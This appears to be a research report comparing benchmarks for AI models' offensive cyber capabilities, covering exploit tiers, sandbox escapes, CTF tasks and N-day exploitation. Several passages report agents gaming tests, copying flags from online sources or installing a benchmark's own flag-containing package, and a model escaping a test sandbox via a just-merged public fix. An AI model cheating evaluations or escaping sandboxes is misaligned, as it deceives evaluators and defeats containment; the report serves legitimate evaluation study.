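| Hardest | The source code from before the fix | The source code and a running copy of the system |
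| Second | A description of the flaw | The general class of weakness |
| Third | A record of where the program crashed | The title of the bug report |
| Easiest | The patch and the fixed code | The full bug report |

For example, one BountyBench flaw let a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another user's project. At the second step, the model learns that the system doesn't check permissions properly. It then learns from the report's title that the bug involves deleting projects, and from the full report how to reproduce it.

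More help did make the tasks easier. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reproduced far more of CyberGym's flaws when it had the crash record or the patch as well as the code than when it had only the code. In BountyBench, the eight agents (models combined with the software that runs them) each exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws when they had the full report, but found and exploited at most 12.5% without any hints.

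However, the best agents with help were not always the best without it. OpenAI's Codex running o3 came first without hints but fourth with the full report. An agent based on GPT-4.1 exploited 55% of the flaws with the report and found none without it. The numbers are small, since 12.5% is only five flaws, but they are a reason not to assume that success with help predicts success without it.

The steps also change the task as well as the amount of help. Without hints, a BountyBench agent can succeed by exploiting any known flaw in that version of the software, or by disrupting the system in certain other ways. With the full report, it has to carry out a specific attack on a specific flaw. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 found slightly more unintended flaws when given only the code, because nothing directed it to the intended one.

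Zhang and colleagues expect the harder steps to become more useful as models improve. In 2025, agents often tied when given little information, and the full report separated them better. Once models solve nearly everything with the full report, evaluators can withhold more of it. But they can't keep making the test harder this way once there is nothing left to withhold. When OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, the suite of web vulnerabilities, it gave GPT-5.6 Sol neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. By the time it tested Astra, OpenAI had retired the suite as saturated.

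Evaluators can only give hints about known flaws, so this method needs past versions or planted flaws. Its hardest test is an old build with no hints, and it can't provide tests of difficulty between that build and the current one.

### Grading by how far an attack gets

ExploitBench's tiers are the stages of an attack on any given V8 bug. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the main setting.

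| Model | Reached the changed code | Triggered the bug | Manipulated memory inside the sandbox | Got at memory outside the sandbox | Took control of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
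| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model reached a harder tier more often than an easier one. This is limited evidence of a good grading, because each stage of an attack normally depends on the one before. Where models stopped is more informative. The four lowest-scoring models triggered some bugs but rarely or never turned one into control over memory. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 gained that control fairly often but almost never escaped the V8 sandbox. Together, the eight public models triggered a bug in 135 cases, manipulated memory inside the sandbox in 54 and got outside it in 2.

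Cheng and colleagues call this boundary a "capability cliff". Models from three companies stopped there, so the obstacle is probably the sandbox and not a quirk of one model's training. A V8 release from before the sandbox existed might therefore be a much easier test.

Mythos Preview manipulated memory inside the sandbox on 35 bugs and got past the sandbox on 21 of them, so it too failed to get out on two-fifths. When Lee and Brumley write that it met no such boundary, they are describing only those 21 bugs.

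Lee and Brumley doubt that longer runs would have got the other models much further. They argue that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but their own measurements contradict this. Mythos Preview averaged 63 turns to reach the changed code, 139 to manipulate memory inside the sandbox and 206 to get outside it. Their better argument is that stalled runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so most of those models had turns left.

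Models that did better on the lower tiers did not always do better on the higher ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro manipulated memory inside the sandbox on more bugs than GPT-5.5 but never escaped it, while GPT-5.5 did. The difficulty of a bug also depended on the model. The public models did best on bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in a browser, and made little progress on bugs in V8's optimising compiler. Mythos Preview used both kinds to take control. Ranking the bugs by the public models' results would have been a poor way to predict which ones Mythos Preview could exploit.

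### Predicting difficulty: how FrontierCyber works

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is the most ambitious attempt to grade real systems by difficulty before any model has attacked them. Its targets include phones, routers, databases, browsers and media software, and their normal defences stay on where the test setup allows. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the model where to look.

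Each task has three parts. The environment is the system under attack, including details such as which apps are on a phone, since one extra app can open or close a way in. The objective is a fixed result, such as reading a user's messages or running code on a server. The configuration is what the model starts with, including its access, tools, information and budget. The model can reach the objective by any route, and it proves success by recovering a hidden value that it could not get otherwise.

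Because nobody knows the route in advance, Irregular has to estimate how hard each task will be. It considers:

- the code: its programming language, readability, complexity and exposure to attackers
- its history: how closely people have already searched it and how many flaws they have found over time
- the attacker's position: starting privileges and available interfaces
- the attack: how many flaws the model will probably have to combine, and how strong the relevant mitigations are

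For a phone or router, Irregular starts with the score of the most similar software. If the attack begins with a web link, for example, Irregular uses the browser's score. It then multiplies this score by factors for the route of attack, the objective and the type of device. The final score puts the task in the Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite band.

After the run, Irregular checks these predictions against what the models did. Experts and an AI assistant examine the solutions, partial successes and techniques, and Irregular uses the findings to calibrate the difficulty scores.

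Irregular labels its pinned builds with known flaws separately from the up-to-date ones, but does not publish separate model scores for the two groups. That breakdown would be the most useful result for anyone interested in old releases.

### Hard tasks that were easier than Medium ones

In a well-ordered series, models should succeed less often in each harder band. Irregular has published results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same fixed version of the benchmark. OpenAI's system card for Sol has results from an earlier version.

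| Model and snapshot | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, earlier | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 80 (6%) | 3 of 69 (4%) | 0 of 12 | 11 of 205 (5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier | 5 of 44 (11%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 0 of 9 | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0 of 7 | 34 of 226 (15%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, later | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0 of 7 | 86 of 226 (38%) |

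On the later snapshot, both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly from Easy to Hard. On the earlier snapshot, Sol did worst on Hard tasks, as expected, but slightly better on Medium than on Easy. Only GPT-5.5's scores on the earlier snapshot fell with each step up in difficulty, but it solved just 11 tasks.

The bands have some use. Astra solved Easy tasks about twice as often as Medium ones, and neither model solved an Elite task. Astra's failure on all seven Elite tasks is fair evidence that they are harder, because a model with an independent 39% chance of solving each would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. Sol's failure is weak evidence, since a model with a 17% chance on each would fail all seven about 27% of the time.

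### Why the order might be wrong

Chance could explain part of the reversal. Irregular doesn't say how many tasks are in each of the later bands. If there were 77 Medium and 67 Hard tasks, as in Sol's earlier test, and the two bands were equally difficult for Astra, a gap of at least nine points in either direction would appear about one time in four. With those counts, Sol's two-point gap would amount to one or two tasks. The two reversals aren't independent evidence, because both models were tested on the same tasks.

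A model's results also vary from run to run. On the bugs that Mythos Preview fully exploited in ExploitBench, it typically did so in only two of three attempts.

The Medium and Hard bands are probably close in difficulty for Astra, or in the wrong order. If Astra's true success rate were 15 points lower on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, chance would produce Hard's nine-point lead in only about one test in a thousand.

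Irregular may have misjudged many tasks. Several of its grading factors, such as how closely people have searched the code, describe what makes a system hard for human researchers, and a model may have different strengths. Experts can misjudge what a model will achieve even when they know the flaw and have the patch. Lee and Brumley describe cases where Mythos Preview got much further with an attack than experienced exploit developers expected.

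Researchers have had similar trouble predicting the difficulty of other AI tasks. *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, tested a statistical predictor that used each task's instructions, a description of its environment and even the correct answer. The predictor scored 0.51, compared with 0.47 for assuming every task was as hard as its benchmark's average. It did better at ranking tasks within a benchmark, but its accuracy was still modest.

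The mix of tasks in each band could also affect the scores. If the Hard band has more databases and the Medium band more phones, the scores may mainly reflect which kind of system the models are better at attacking. An error in one of the factors for phones would also put many phone tasks in the wrong band. Because FrontierCyber can set several objectives for one system, a single newly found flaw might solve more than one task and raise the whole band's score. Irregular has not published results by type of system, so outsiders can't check any of this.

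### Irregular's answer

Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction can be wrong and says evaluators should judge capability from results across the whole suite. It expects many independent tasks to give a clear signal despite the errors.

This works well for comparing two models, because moving tasks between bands would not change how many each one solved. Of the 226 tasks, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. It works less well for placing a model on a difficulty scale. Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach, and by that definition Sol and Astra are tied, since both solved some Hard tasks and no Elite ones. A larger suite would average out random errors in the predictions, but it would not correct a factor that makes a whole type of system look harder than it is.

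Calibration could correct the order, but the published results still use the predicted bands. If Irregular moves tasks according to how Sol and Astra did on them, the new bands will fit those two models almost automatically. Testing the new bands would require checking that the next model's scores also fall as the bands get harder.

### Measuring difficulty from the results

Other researchers estimate difficulty from which models solve which tasks instead of predicting it. They often use the Rasch model, which assigns each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability increases relative to difficulty.

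Different agents seem to find broadly the same tasks hard, even though people struggle to predict which ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted the Rasch model, which gives each task a single difficulty number, to results from many agents and benchmarks. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the fitted model assigned the successful one a higher chance of success about 94% of the time. But this figure comes from the same results used to fit the model, and part of the agreement between agents may come from some benchmarks being much harder than others.

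In the Rasch model, ability is a single number, so an improvement in ability should multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every task. On FrontierCyber, Astra's odds were about 10 times Sol's on Easy tasks, 2.4 times on Medium and 3.1 times on Hard. Some of that difference may be chance. It could also arise if the Medium and Hard bands each mix fairly easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, so that a better model quickly solves the easy ones and then makes little further progress.

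Estimating difficulty from models' results also has a limit for the hardest tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) ran 11 agents four times each on 250 defensive security tasks, and estimated that even the best agent would fail 66 of the tasks more than half the time, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78. When every agent fails a task on every attempt, the results show only that it is hard for all of them. Evaluators could therefore use this method to rank old releases that some models can already break, but not to measure how much harder the current version is.

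### Difficulty changes over time

Even an accurate grading goes out of date, because disclosures make the same target easier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how quickly this can happen. The model had to escape from a sandboxed program. It searched the program's public code history and found a fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and the model used it to escape about five hours after the merge. The fix reached users four days later.

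This drift is why Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. Sol's total rose from 10% on the earlier snapshot to 15% on the later one, and its Hard score nearly tripled. Drift could have contributed, but so could different tasks or changes to the software that ran the model. Comparing Sol's earlier total with Astra's would suggest that Astra solved four times as large a share of the tasks, but on the same snapshot it solved about two and a half times as many.

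Most of the flaws that people will ever report in a very old release may already be public, so its difficulty has probably finished much of its drift, while newer releases have more ahead. For example, when Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, it also gave attackers clues to any of them that were present in Firefox 149. A pinned copy of Firefox 149 could have become much easier within weeks, while a copy from ten years earlier would have changed far less. In a series of releases, those closest to the current version would therefore tend to become easier fastest, and the gaps in difficulty between releases would shift.

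Irregular's rule only partly solves this for old releases. If a test runs offline with the same tools, a pinned release should be as hard for the same model next year as it is today. But a model whose training data include more of the disclosures has an advantage over another model, even when both are run on the same day.

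## How do old releases compare with purpose-built capture-the-flag tasks?

Evaluators can avoid a target's public history by writing the target themselves. The designer of a CTF task builds a small program or server with a deliberate flaw, hides a flag behind it, and checks that the flaw leads to the flag. Evaluators can also adapt tasks from public CTF competitions. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that AISI has done both. It commissioned private tasks first, because it knew better than competition organisers which risks it wanted to measure.

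### What CTF tasks do well

CTF tasks are easy to grade. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one, so nobody has to judge how the model got in. Most tasks need no more than a few containers, so they are easy to repeat. This suits AISI, which often has only a short time with a new model before its release.

The designer of a CTF task also knows that a solution exists, so a model that fails has missed something that works. When a model fails on an old release, the evaluators often cannot tell whether a complete attack was possible, as with the 20 recent V8 bugs OpenAI used.

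Human solving times give evaluators a measure of difficulty. Competition tasks often come with these times, because hundreds of people may already have tried them. Cybench, a set of 40 public tasks from professional competitions, uses the time that the first team needed. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) reports that the hardest task took 747 times as long as the easiest. In the original tests, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than eleven minutes. These times ranked the tasks by difficulty much more cleanly than Irregular's predictions did for FrontierCyber.

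For private tasks, somebody has to pay experts to complete each task or estimate how long it would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute has timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It warns that even measured times predict a model's success only roughly, since AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly.

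AISI also sorts its CTF tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An expert task typically requires more than ten years' experience. Models' average success on apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in a later review by AISI, and no model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The levels have therefore already let evaluators see progress on easier tasks before any model completed the hardest ones, which is what a series of old releases is supposed to do.

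AISI's longest tasks are now too easy to show the limits of some models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task would have to be for them to fail, which is part of why it keeps the limit.

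Two differences could explain why Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks but had a perfect score on the longest ones. AISI received a newer version of the model between the two reports. Skill level and solving time are also different measures of difficulty, since a task can require rare skill without taking long, so a model can do better on one measure than the other.

### What happens when the answers are public

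Answers to public CTF tasks are as widely available as those for old releases, because competitors often publish their solutions. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models on 180 tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and then on five live competitions in 2025. With three attempts per task, the models solved an average of 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones.

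Competition ratings suggest that the two groups were about equally hard. These ratings cover whole events rather than single tasks, so Lee and colleagues call their evidence of contamination suggestive. When the researchers averaged scores over two kinds of agent software, the three models ranked in the same order on both groups. Exposure may therefore have inflated the scores without changing the ranking, but the evidence for this is weak because the models solved so few of the new tasks.

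Leaks during a test are easier to prove. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. Once, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains every flag. NIST also caught o3 and GPT-5 finding answers to Cybench tasks online.

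Even without a leak, a matching flag does not prove that the model carried out an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four public benchmarks. Only 62–87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark, came from a demonstrated exploit. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17–23% and changed the ranking of the models.

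The model seems to have relied on memory in few of these cases. In 127 attempts, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled 9. In other attempts, the model read the flag from the target without first showing an exploit.

In a capture-the-flag task, a model that finds the flag in a readable file may not have attacked anything. This is a more serious problem than a model exploiting an unassigned flaw in ExploitGym, because that model has still broken real software.

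### Why AISI moved to simulated networks

Ghanem describes several ways CTF tasks differ from the attacks AISI worries about. Nearly all the tasks run on Linux servers, while company networks also use Windows and other systems. Every machine on a task's network can usually reach every other, and there are few false leads. Few tasks include defenders who watch for intruders, although avoiding them is probably the first ability Ghanem would want to check. Much of a real attack is also dull searching, which competition designers leave out because players would not enjoy it. Models may get stuck on that kind of work, so a test without it can miss an important obstacle.

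In a capture-the-flag task, as He and colleagues point out, the player knows which machine to attack and that it has a flaw. The task's wording and code can reveal even more. One of the old tasks that Lee and colleagues used was called "target_practice". Its description included advice to aim carefully and a hint to make the program jump somewhere. The program contained a function named "cat_flag", whose only purpose was to print the flag.

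Ghanem accepts that designers could fix each of these weaknesses separately, for example by adding a monitoring system or decoy machines. AISI chose to build whole simulated networks instead, to rely less on proxies for the systems it cares about. Such networks are harder to make, and the people with the skills to make them are usually busy defending real networks.

One of AISI's networks, The Last Ones, represents a company and requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defenders either, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack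 a well-defended system.

Replacing capture-the-flag tasks with old releases would give evaluators more realistic software, but not a more realistic attack campaign. An old release is the full program people used, nobody arranged its parts to lead to a flag, and there may be several ways to break into it. But an old version of a browser running alone in a container has no network for the attacker to cross and no defenders to avoid.

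### Do short tasks predict long attacks?

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its Atomic suite and CyScenarioBench. Atomic has 22 short, well-defined challenges of three types, and CyScenarioBench has 10 long scenarios in which the model has to plan and carry out an attack in many stages.

| Irregular's tests | Average success, Sol | Average success, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
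| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It also solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for Sol. Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol on the scenarios but was still unreliable, failing about two-fifths of its attempts. An evaluator who saw only the first two rows would conclude that both models were excellent and nearly equal.

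A small difference in reliability, too small to see clearly in 22 easy tasks, could produce the whole gap between Astra and Sol. Suppose a scenario has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 97.4% of the time will finish 59% of its attempts, because 0.974²⁰ is about 0.59. A model that succeeds at each step 93.7% of the time will finish only 27%. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the short tasks measure the wrong skills.

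Long attacks may also need abilities that the short tasks don't test, such as recovering from a failed plan. Irregular designed its scenarios to test this, but its published results do not show where the failed attempts ended. AISI's experience suggests that particular obstacles matter. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment.

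Astra was better than Sol at everything except avoiding detection, which suggests that avoiding detection is a separate skill. A suite of short tasks can reveal such a weakness only if its designers thought to test for it.

Scores on short tasks can also make one model look better than another that is equally good at long attacks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. So the short tasks slightly overstated GLM-5.2's ability.

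Models scored near the maximum on short tasks well before they could reliably complete long attacks. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on AISI's longest CTF tasks but completed The Last Ones, a long attack, in only 3 of 10 attempts. It also scored 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level CTF tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and 93.1% on CVE-Bench, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announces that the company is retiring both sets, which it had used to decide whether a model reached the High threshold.

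CVE-Bench has saturated even though it consists of 40 real flaws in web applications. A test built on an old release can saturate too, but a newer release already exists to replace it, whereas somebody has to write the next capture-the-flag task.

David Slater of Armadin told Axios in July 2026 that existing tests cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals". Slater has a commercial interest in this claim because Armadin sells AI-run attack testing. But AISI's decision to build simulated networks supports his view.

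### Planted flaws in real software

Some test builders use real code with planted flaws. An early example is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2025), which used a copy of the web server Nginx with 14 planted flaws from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each task targeted one flaw, and Ristea and Mavroudis repaired the other 13 so that a model could not succeed through one of those.

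The test was easier than searching the whole of Nginx for flaws, because the model received the files that contained the flaw and only had to trigger the right kind of memory error. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, triggered 13 of the 14 flaws at a cost of about $106, which left the set little room to measure better models. The smaller o3-mini triggered 10 for less than $9.

The designers knew exactly where the flaws were but still misjudged their difficulty. They had rated nine of them as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.5 triggered three of the four rated hard but only one of the three rated easy. Most models failed on one "easy" flaw because it depended on a non-standard option that they could not work out from the code they received. A real Nginx release would probably not pose that obstacle.

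The flaws were new to the models at the time, but the competition's organisers had published the solutions. Ristea and Mavroudis recognised that later models might be trained on them. Planted flaws can therefore become contaminated, as real ones do.

### Large programs that nobody has published

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Analysts need this skill for malware and closed-source commercial software. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues wrote 19 programs for the benchmark from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines each (*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, 2026). The programs include games, file compressors and harmless imitations of malware. The team compiled them in different ways, some with protections against analysis, to make 262 targets with six tasks each.

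Spence and colleagues gave two models three versions of a file-compression task to test whether the programs had to be both large and private. Each version came in the same eight builds.

| Program | Builds solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Builds solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost per build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90–1.60 |
| Public compressor with about 200 changed lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19–2.78 |
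| Large and private | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24–31 |

The small program was easy for both models, although it could not have been in their training data. The modified public program was also easy, which Spence and colleagues attribute to its code being in the training data. The models' results differed only on the large private program. This is one small experiment on a single kind of task, but it suggests that a program must be both private and large to distinguish between models.

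An old release of open-source software most resembles the second row, but the comparison probably exaggerates the problem for exploitation tests. In reverse engineering, a model that recognises a program has already completed much of the task. A test such as ExploitGym gives the model the source code, so recognising the program helps much less than remembering a specific flaw in it.

Writing everything in SRE-Bench from scratch took over 5,000 hours of expert time, or more than 260 hours per program, and the benchmark did not stay hard for long. OpenAI reports that Astra fully solved 99.2% of the targets within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. Astra solved 88.0% with a single attempt, so it could still become more reliable, but the benchmark has little room left to show that a stronger model can solve more targets within four attempts.

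Sol's score depended heavily on the test conditions. Spence and colleagues' standard test allowed one attempt of up to six hours, with public safeguards in place. Under those conditions, Sol fully solved only 31.5% of the targets they could grade.

Purpose-built programs can also contain accidental clues. In an early build of SRE-Bench, an agent found a hidden feature by searching the compiled program for text, because the feature's name was still readable. The team removed the name and ran further checks for shortcuts. To keep the tasks secret, the team does not release the programs but tests other researchers' models on request.

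### Flags on current software

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is a capture-the-flag benchmark that uses real software instead of artificial targets. Each task hides a flag behind the software, and the model receives the source code. Astra solved 10 of the 22 tasks and Sol solved 1. Astra did best on runtimes, which execute other programs, breaking 4 of 5. It broke 5 of 14 file parsers and 1 of 3 proxies that control outgoing network traffic.

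Astra had a perfect average on Irregular's short vulnerability tasks but scored 45% on Sandbox Bench, which suggests that the difficulty of a CTF task depends more on the choice of target than on the use of flags. The two tests come from different organisations and may differ in other ways, but a flag is only a method of grading, and ExploitGym uses flags on old software too.

Sandbox Bench will not stay free of contamination. OpenAI is reporting its zero-days to the software's maintainers, and once the maintainers publish fixes, the targets will be old releases with known flaws.

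The table compares the main kinds of target. It groups SRE-Bench with private CTF-style tasks, although SRE-Bench's programs are much larger than usual for such tasks.

| | Old releases | Current releases | Planted flaws | Private CTF tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real code and flaws, but a rebuilt copy may have the wrong defences | The software of concern, though evaluators sometimes switch off a defence | Real code with invented flaws | Usually small, with no defenders; SRE-Bench's programs are larger |
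| Exposure in training data | High, because fixes and write-ups are public | None for zero-days, but models can find recent fixes online | Low until somebody publishes the answers, as with Nginx | Low while the tasks stay private |
| Known difficulty | Age is a weak guide, and a complete attack may be impossible | Nobody knows the route in advance, and Irregular's predictions were partly out of order | A solution exists, but the Nginx ratings were unreliable | A solution exists, and evaluators can time people |
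| Repeatability | The build stays fixed, but later models may know more about it | Poor, because software changes and a published flaw is no longer a clean test | The build stays fixed, but published answers can spoil it | Good while the tasks stay secret, until models saturate them |
| Cost | About ten hours per flaw in the largest manual effort, less with automation | 41 hours of running time for OpenAI's browser attack, plus expert supervision | Under $9 to run o3-mini on all 14 Nginx flaws, which the researchers got ready-made | A few containers for a simple task, but over 5,000 expert hours for SRE-Bench |

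## What does success on an old release say about current systems?

When a model breaks an old release, anyone who still runs that release is at risk, whether the model found the flaw itself or remembered it from a write-up. For people who have updated, the result is only indirect evidence of risk, because the maintainers may since have fixed the flaw and added defences, which could make the current release much harder to break.

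### People who have not updated

An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to work out where the flaw was, then attack people who have not installed the patch. This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models could speed this up. The researchers used 18 security patches for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mozilla shipped the patches in Firefox 148 and 149, in February and March 2026. For each patch, the models received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no internet access, and the researchers removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for the flaw.

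With three attempts per patch, Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for 2. The models then had three attempts to turn each crash into a working exploit that ran its own code and read a secret file. Mythos Preview built 8, Opus 4.8 built 2, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built 1 each, and the other two models built none.

Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. These are the best times from three attempts at each flaw, so a typical attempt would take longer. Even so, the model was far quicker than Mozilla's release process, which took a median of 19 days to release a fix after it appeared in the public source code.

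During those 19 days, even users with the newest Firefox were in much the same position as people on an old release, because the fix was public but Mozilla had not yet shipped it to them. A current release can therefore already contain N-days. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a similar gap when it escaped the sandbox in Irregular's test, relying on a fix that was less than an hour old when the test began.

Mozilla has since shortened the delay. It now ships small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September 2026, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. Mozilla also keeps its internal reports on fixed bugs private until most users have updated, but that would not have stopped the models in this study, which worked without them.

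The second half of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs, automatically reconstructed code and a short public advisory. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system. It also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8 crashed the system using 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 using 13 each, but none of these three models gained full control.

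Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to change how it rates flaws, because Mythos Preview caused crashes through 13 of the 14 flaws (out of 21) that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. But the ratings are about exploitation, so the crashes don't contradict them. Only seven flaws were rated higher, so if the eight exploits used eight different flaws, at least one of those flaws was rated low. The study describes one exploit of a low-rated flaw. If there were no others, Microsoft's ratings were a very good guide to which flaws the model could exploit.

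Both sets of exploits are only part of an attack on somebody's computer. The browser exploits worked on SpiderMonkey by itself, and in Firefox the process sandbox would still contain them. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine, so the attacker must first get access some other way. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

People who miss updates are still badly exposed, because each release they skip leaves more publicly fixed flaws in their software, and an attacker may need only one. Only 3 of the 18 SpiderMonkey patches came with Firefox 149. If Mythos Preview's eight exploits each used a different flaw, at least five worked on the engine of Firefox 147, so a user who missed a single update could have been exposed to all five.

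Firefox is close to the best case for patching, because it downloads updates automatically. Xiao and colleagues point out that N-days have done most of their harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch. Industrial control systems and medical devices, for example, may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for the manufacturer to supply new firmware.

The number of known flaws that models can exploit is also growing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

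### Firefox 147 becomes an old release

One published test began with a current release and continued after that release had become old. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025. But Opus 4.6 was much worse at using the flaws than at finding them, and built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

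Mozilla released the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February. Anthropic then turned the exploitation task into a fixed test on Firefox 147 and published the first scores on 7 April, when that version had been out of date for six weeks. By November, Mozilla was describing features of Firefox 157.

The model receives a collection of crashes that Opus 4.6 found, sorted into 50 categories. It gets five attempts at each category, 250 in total. To succeed, it has to run its own code and copy a secret file. Each attempt starts from an assigned category, but the model can switch to a more promising crash.

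The table compares the results with those of another Anthropic test, named OSS-Fuzz after the Google service. That test uses about 830 entry points into fully patched builds of 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw without any hints. To get the top score, it must gain control over what the program does next.

| Model | Firefox 147, known crashes supplied: full exploits in 250 attempts | Patched open-source software: targets with the top score | Patched open-source software: at least a crash |
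|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 0 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 4 | 79.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 177 (70.8%) | 12 | 76.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 13 | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 (98.0%) | 17 | 78.7% |

Two figures in the table differ between Anthropic's system cards. Mythos Preview's success rate on Firefox 147 is 72.4% in its own card but 70.8% in the later card for Mythos 5. The table uses the 70.8% figure because Anthropic ran Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 with the same agent software for that card's comparison. Opus 4.8's crash rate on the patched software is 61.5% in the Mythos 5 card but 38.5% in the Opus 5 card. Those rates add up to exactly 100%, so the Opus 5 card probably lists the failure rate by mistake.

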